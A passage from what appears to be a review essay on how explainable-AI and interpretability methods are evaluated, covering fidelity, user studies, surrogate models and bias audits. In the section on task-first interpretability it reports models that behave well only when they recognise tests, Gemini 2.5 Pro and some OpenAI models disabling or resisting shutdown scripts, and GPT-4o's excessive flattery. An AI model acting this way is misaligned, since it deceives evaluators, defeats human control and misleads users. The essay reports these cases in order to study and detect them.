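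Trust is an especially misleading measure because people should trust a model only when it is right, and a single rating doesn't show whether they do. *Unifying VXAI* cites research in which people accepted predictions more readily when they came with an explanation, often without examining it. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that explanations with high measured fidelity can also mislead users into trusting a biased model.

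Researchers still rely on opinions, partly because specialists' time is scarce. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) built a display that puts rules extracted from a model next to heat maps from SHAP and LIME, so that users can see where the methods disagree. Three specialists tried it and said that it helped them identify influential features and avoid trusting predictions too much. One participant, who was new to explanation methods, had trouble connecting the rules with the heat maps. Such comments are useful for improving the display, but to find out whether it reduces excessive trust, the researchers would have to include some wrong predictions and count how often people accept them with and without it.

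Liao and colleagues suggest a similar test for explanations that support decisions, in which people judge from the explanation whether a prediction is uncertain and researchers compare their answers with the truth. The test would take little more effort to run than a questionnaire. But it is still a simplified task, and it would have the weakness that Buçinca and colleagues identified, since it makes people study explanations that they might ignore at work. Ratings may be a better guide to whether people will choose to read an explanation, which they must do before it can help them.

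## How researchers choose a criterion, and what they dispute

Most papers on explainable AI claim that their explanations are useful, and over half claim to test whether the explanations are faithful to the model, but few test them on people. Researchers disagree about whether to start from a task or from an understanding of the model, and whether a simplified explanation is ever good enough for a high-stakes decision.

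### What papers and practitioners test

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) analysed 617 papers published at three large machine-learning conferences between 2023 and 2025. They searched abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then discarded papers on other subjects and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each remaining paper claimed.

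| What the paper claims | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Its main contribution is a new method | 77% |
| Its experiments show a practical benefit, such as finding a fault | 76% |
| It tests whether explanations are faithful | 56% |
| It includes a user study | 11% |
| It defines explainability or interpretability mathematically | 11% |

These figures count claims, so a paper with a weak test counts as much as one with a strong test. The figures also overlap, with at least 32% of the papers claiming both a faithfulness test and a practical benefit, and at least 65% claiming a benefit without a user study. The figure for faithfulness may be low partly because half the papers are about models that people can read directly, which need no separate explanation.

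Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. With such a small sample, the true rate of agreement could be from about 69% to 97%. Errors matter most for rare claims, because a few false positives among the many papers without user studies could account for much of the 11% counted as having them. At two other conferences in 2025, the share of papers with user studies was 19% (computer vision) and 20% (language), but these percentages are consistent with samples of only 26 and 56 papers.

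An earlier review by Nauta and colleagues (2023) found that one in three papers relied entirely on anecdotal evidence. Moshkovitz and colleagues quote this result but did not count such papers themselves, so the two reviews don't show whether practice has improved.

They also surveyed 34 people who had used post hoc methods, about 70% of them in academia, on how they checked that an explanation was correct. Respondents could give several answers. The most common check, reported by 15, was comparison with expert knowledge, which mainly measures plausibility. Thirteen said they ran sanity checks suited to their field, 12 used a quantitative measure and four ran a user study. Eight had not checked, and five of those assumed the explanation was right because it matched their expectations.

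Even so, 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that practitioners ignore the existing measures because nobody has shown the measures are relevant to their work. They may be right, but respondents weren't asked why they avoided the measures, and some may not have known which one to use.

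### Starting from a task

The most prominent recent argument for putting tasks first is Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team behind it had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. It moved away from that goal partly because better reconstruction scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had not helped it learn much about what SAEs were useful for.

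The team now starts with a distant goal, such as stopping future models from behaving well only when they think someone is testing them. It then picks a proxy task, a related problem that it can measure on current models. Researchers try simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and use more complicated ones only if those fail.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gives an example from Anthropic. Tests found no misaligned behaviour (roughly, acting against the developers' intentions) in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers measured how its internal activity differed between prompts describing a test and prompts describing a real user, then subtracted that difference while testing the model. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

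This was a useful result from a very partial understanding of the model. But Google DeepMind acknowledges that the subtracted direction could also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused some of the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts that this happened, but the 8% figure can't rule it out without knowledge of what else the direction does.

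In another example, the team explained a model's behaviour without looking inside it. While solving a series of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Some OpenAI coding models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so this explanation applies to Gemini's behaviour but not to shutdown resistance in general.

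Researchers risk optimising the proxy and losing sight of the goal. For example, a lie detector might score perfectly by looking for statements such as "I should lie now" but miss every model that deceives without saying so. The DeepMind team recommends checking regularly for such failures, but it has no general way to tell when a proxy has stopped tracking the goal. This is difficult to tell because the goal often concerns models that don't exist yet.

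### Testing the measures themselves

Moshkovitz and colleagues want to start from the tasks of the people who use explanations. They define completeness as covering enough of the model's behaviour, evidence or decision logic for the intended use. If a heat map correctly marks a lesion that a radiologist has already found, it may be faithful, but it is incomplete for the radiologist because it doesn't help with the diagnosis or with what to do next.

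Since user studies are expensive, some researchers propose checking whether an automated measure predicts how well people do on a particular task. They would score several explainers on the measure, have people do the task with each one, and see whether the better-scoring explainers helped more. If so, they could use the measure to compare new explainers for that task, and occasionally run human tests to confirm the results.

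This is a sensible compromise, but validating a measure would take a lot of data. With six explainers, as in Colin and colleagues' comparison with deletion scores, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A measure could be quite useful and still miss that threshold. It could also stop predicting success on the task once people design explainers to score well on it.

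One objection is that deep learning advanced quickly even though researchers developed its methods long before they had a good theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that those researchers could see whether their models' predictions were improving. They argue that explainability has no equally clear signal, so more methods could add to the confusion. They mainly criticize methods that claim to help users, and they explicitly exempt research that aims to understand how models work.

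### Starting from understanding

Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the goal that DeepMind gave up. He compares testing behaviour to finding a software fault by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a small, possibly misleading clue, whereas a debugger shows the program's state directly and can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Direct inspection matters most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is well-intentioned or that it is only pretending to be.

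Gao also argues that future systems may look very different from current ones. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will stop working, while a method found by trial and error could fail without warning.

He also argues that research aimed at understanding can measure its progress. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests of a circuit, so researchers can make progress by passing successively stricter tests. The indirect-object circuit of 2022 contained 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, under a somewhat stricter ablation test.

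The comparison is too favorable to the new method, because Gao's team trained new models with sparse connections instead of explaining an existing one. Gao acknowledges this and expects the techniques could be extended to existing models. For now, the result better supports the claim that people can build more readable models than the claim that they can read the ones already in use.

A reply posted under Gao's essay argues that full understanding is impossible because models contain more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because a perfect answer requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the model that would change it. Backup components, like those in the indirect-object circuit, make this a practical difficulty too. If the aim is only to give better-supported answers than behavioural tests can,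 it is unclear how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one.

I think this reply is convincing against complete understanding as a target.

 It is weaker against Gao's practical case, since a debugger is useful to programmers who will never understand every line of the program.

Another worry is that measurable tasks will crowd out understanding, even if researchers say they want both. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a personal blog post by yogesh, describes two ways to score research, one based on learning how a model works and the other on improving a chosen number. Studying a model's internals is slow and expensive. If such work has to beat cheaper methods that ignore the internals, the projects that survive will be those that improved the number, whether or not they taught anyone about the model.

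Google DeepMind's partial answer is that a proxy task can itself test understanding. Researchers can use their hypothesis to predict the effect of an intervention and then check the prediction. The audits of models with hidden objectives also test understanding. The team would welcome a complicated method if it demonstrably worked. But this answer doesn't help a line of research that needs ten years before it can make a testable prediction.

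Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, responded to the pragmatic vision with a story about Venetian glassmaking. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, had already argued that AI needs deep theories as much as epidemiology needs genetics. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but its members disagree about how many. The team expects that too many will, because they enjoy it, and suggests that these researchers stop after about two weeks to look for a task that confirms what they have found.

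Much of the dispute is therefore about how to divide researchers' time. The DeepMind team says it finds it hard to tell whether too many researchers work on ambitious reverse-engineering. The conference survey doesn't settle this either, because it recorded that three quarters of papers claim a practical benefit but not how many compared their method with a simple alternative.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes a way to combine the two approaches. Researchers would train an AI assistant on a task that requires knowledge of another model's internals, such as predicting that model's behaviour from its activity. One part of the assistant would compress the activity into a short list of concepts, and another would answer questions using only that list, which people could inspect.

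This makes completeness to the model a training objective. The assistant could still predict well from concepts that people misread, so a good score wouldn't show that anyone understands the model. The essay suggests also rewarding the assistant when its answers help people, which would address this problem if the reward were based on how well real people do on new questions.

### When is a simplification acceptable?

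Rudin's objection to imperfect surrogates applies to both camps. She argues that people affected by a high-stakes decision shouldn't have to rely on an explanation that may be wrong in their case. She would instead start with a model that people can read.

The lender's surrogate, "approve if income is high enough", shows why a fidelity of 97% isn't enough to answer her question. Comparing its outputs with the model's reveals the 30 disagreements. But the surrogate and the model both refuse ten other applicants, who have attribute B and a low income, so these cases count as agreement. The surrogate implies that a higher income would help these applicants, although the model would still refuse them.

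Sullivan (2024) replies in *SIDEs* that a false explanation is not necessarily a bad one. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that particles don't interact, but the assumption helps physicists see what matters at low pressure and high temperature. By contrast, a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution ignored road emissions beyond five kilometres but tracked farm emissions much further. This made farms look more responsible than they were, and the modellers later removed the assumption.

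On the view of simplification that Sullivan adopts, an explanation may distort only what makes no difference to the result. She gives two ways to test this. Let $b$ be the black box, $e$ the explanation's own predictions, $X$ the features of one case and $I_e$ the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The map rule requires

$$b(x)=e(x)\quad\text{for every input }x,$$

and the elimination rule requires

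$$b(X\setminus Y)=b(X)\quad\text{for every }Y\subset I_e.$$

The map rule requires perfect fidelity. Under the elimination rule, removing supposedly irrelevant features must not change the decision. The lender's surrogate treats B as irrelevant, but removing B changes the decision for 30 applicants, so the surrogate fails the elimination rule for them.

Sullivan also considers requiring a rule to hold only with some minimum probability, and thinks this could be appropriate for finding faults or biases. In the lender's case, though, both rules hold for 970 of the 1,000 applicants, so the surrogate would pass a 95% threshold while hiding the bias. A threshold is safer if it applies separately to each group that matters.

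She defends simplification but concludes that LIME and SHAP, two of today's popular explainers, risk failing her tests. She cites a comparison in which the best method reached only about 85% agreement with the black box. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would reverse a decision, can be good advice and still mislead people about why the decision was made. Advice on getting a loan should mention only things the applicant can change, so it may leave out race or sex even when one of them was the main reason for the refusal.

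Sullivan recognises that the comparison with physics also has a limit. Physicists know that the gas law fails at high pressure and have other equations for those conditions, but someone refused a loan seldom knows where a surrogate fails. An explanation therefore needs both a stated purpose and an account of its known limits that its users can understand.

Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer readable models where feasible, but accept that nobody knows how to build a readable equivalent of many modern systems, including large language models. For those systems, the practical question is which errors in an explanation a particular user can tolerate.

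### Choosing a criterion in three cases

The table applies these arguments to three common purposes.

| | Replacing a model | Auditing it for one known bias | Searching for unknown faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Quality of the new model's decisions | Accuracy about that attribute's effect | Confirmed faults found, and failures predicted in advance |
| Inputs to test | Cases the new model will face | Pairs that differ only in the attribute, plus whole groups | Ordinary, rare and deliberately difficult cases |
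| Baseline to beat | A simple model trained directly on the data | Running the model on the pairs | Behavioural testing with the same budget |
| Most serious error | The costliest wrong decision | Missing a real bias | Missing a severe fault |

Suppose the lender wants to replace its model with the income rule. As Zhou argued, accuracy then matters more than fidelity. The rule and the model differ only on the 30 applicants who have B and a high enough income. If 27 of them would repay, the rule makes 24 more correct decisions than the model. But the lender has to count costs as well as errors. If each repaid loan earns one unit and each default costs ten, lending to all 30 loses three units if 27 repay and gains eight if 28 do. The lender may have no repayment data on these applicants because the old model refused them all. It could learn more by approving a small random sample of them.

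If the lender wants new software that makes the same decisions as the old model, fidelity is the right criterion, and all 30 differences are errors. In either case, a simple model trained directly on the data is a useful comparison, because if it does as well as the surrogate, copying the black box had no benefit.

An auditor who suspects that B affects decisions needs a different test. Removing B from the 40 applicants who have it changes 30 decisions, as before, and adding it to the other 960 changes 720, so the decision depends on B for 750 of the 1,000 applicants. An explainer is worth using here only if it takes less work than these runs or shows something they don't.

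A subtler bias takes more pairs to detect. If changing the attribute alters a share $p$ of decisions, the chance that $n$ random pairs show no effect is $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one change, the auditor needs 59 pairs when $p$ is 5% and 299 when it is 1%.

Such pairs can still miss a bias that works through another feature. If people with B mostly live in a few districts and the model penalises those districts, changing B alone has no effect. The auditor should also compare approval rates for whole groups, then look for the features responsible for any gap.

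Language models make it harder to isolate the attribute. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translator that gives "the doctor" a masculine form in Spanish. A neuron seems to cause this, but in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could represent either the profession or the sex, and only a profession neuron would suggest a bias. The auditor needs sentences about female doctors and about men in other jobs to find out which one it represents. For a concept the auditor already knows, a new tool should also have to beat the simple probes that outperformed SAEs.

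Researchers looking for unknown faults can't list the relevant features in advance. It therefore matters more that an explanation covers all of the model's behaviour, because nobody knows which parts are safe to leave out. Average fidelity to the model is still a poor guide, since a severe fault may affect very few inputs.

Behavioural testing is a strong baseline. Potts, who is optimistic about interpretability in the long run, says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it fail. He points out that people noticed GPT-4o's excessive flattery of users from its behaviour, and that there is no public account of anyone finding or fixing the problem by analysing the model's internals. But he expects behavioural tests to become less reliable as the stakes rise.

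A tool can be worth using even if it finds no more faults than behavioural testing, because it may find different ones. Suppose one team tests behaviour and finds 20 faults, while another studies the internals and finds 15, ten of which the first team also found. Together they have found 25. The first team found two thirds of the faults that the second team found, so if it found the same share of all faults, there are about 30 in total and five remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the faults one team finds are no easier for the other team to find than the rest. If the model conceals a fault from both teams, that assumption fails and the true total would be higher.

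Lee and colleagues add that an explanation should predict failures before anyone sees them. To test this, researchers can use the explanation to choose 100 new inputs on which they expect the model to fail, and ask experienced testers without the explanation to choose another 100. If the model fails on 30 of the first set and 25 of the second, the explanation helped a little at most. If it fails on 30 of the first and 3 of the second, the explanation identified a weakness the testers did not know about.
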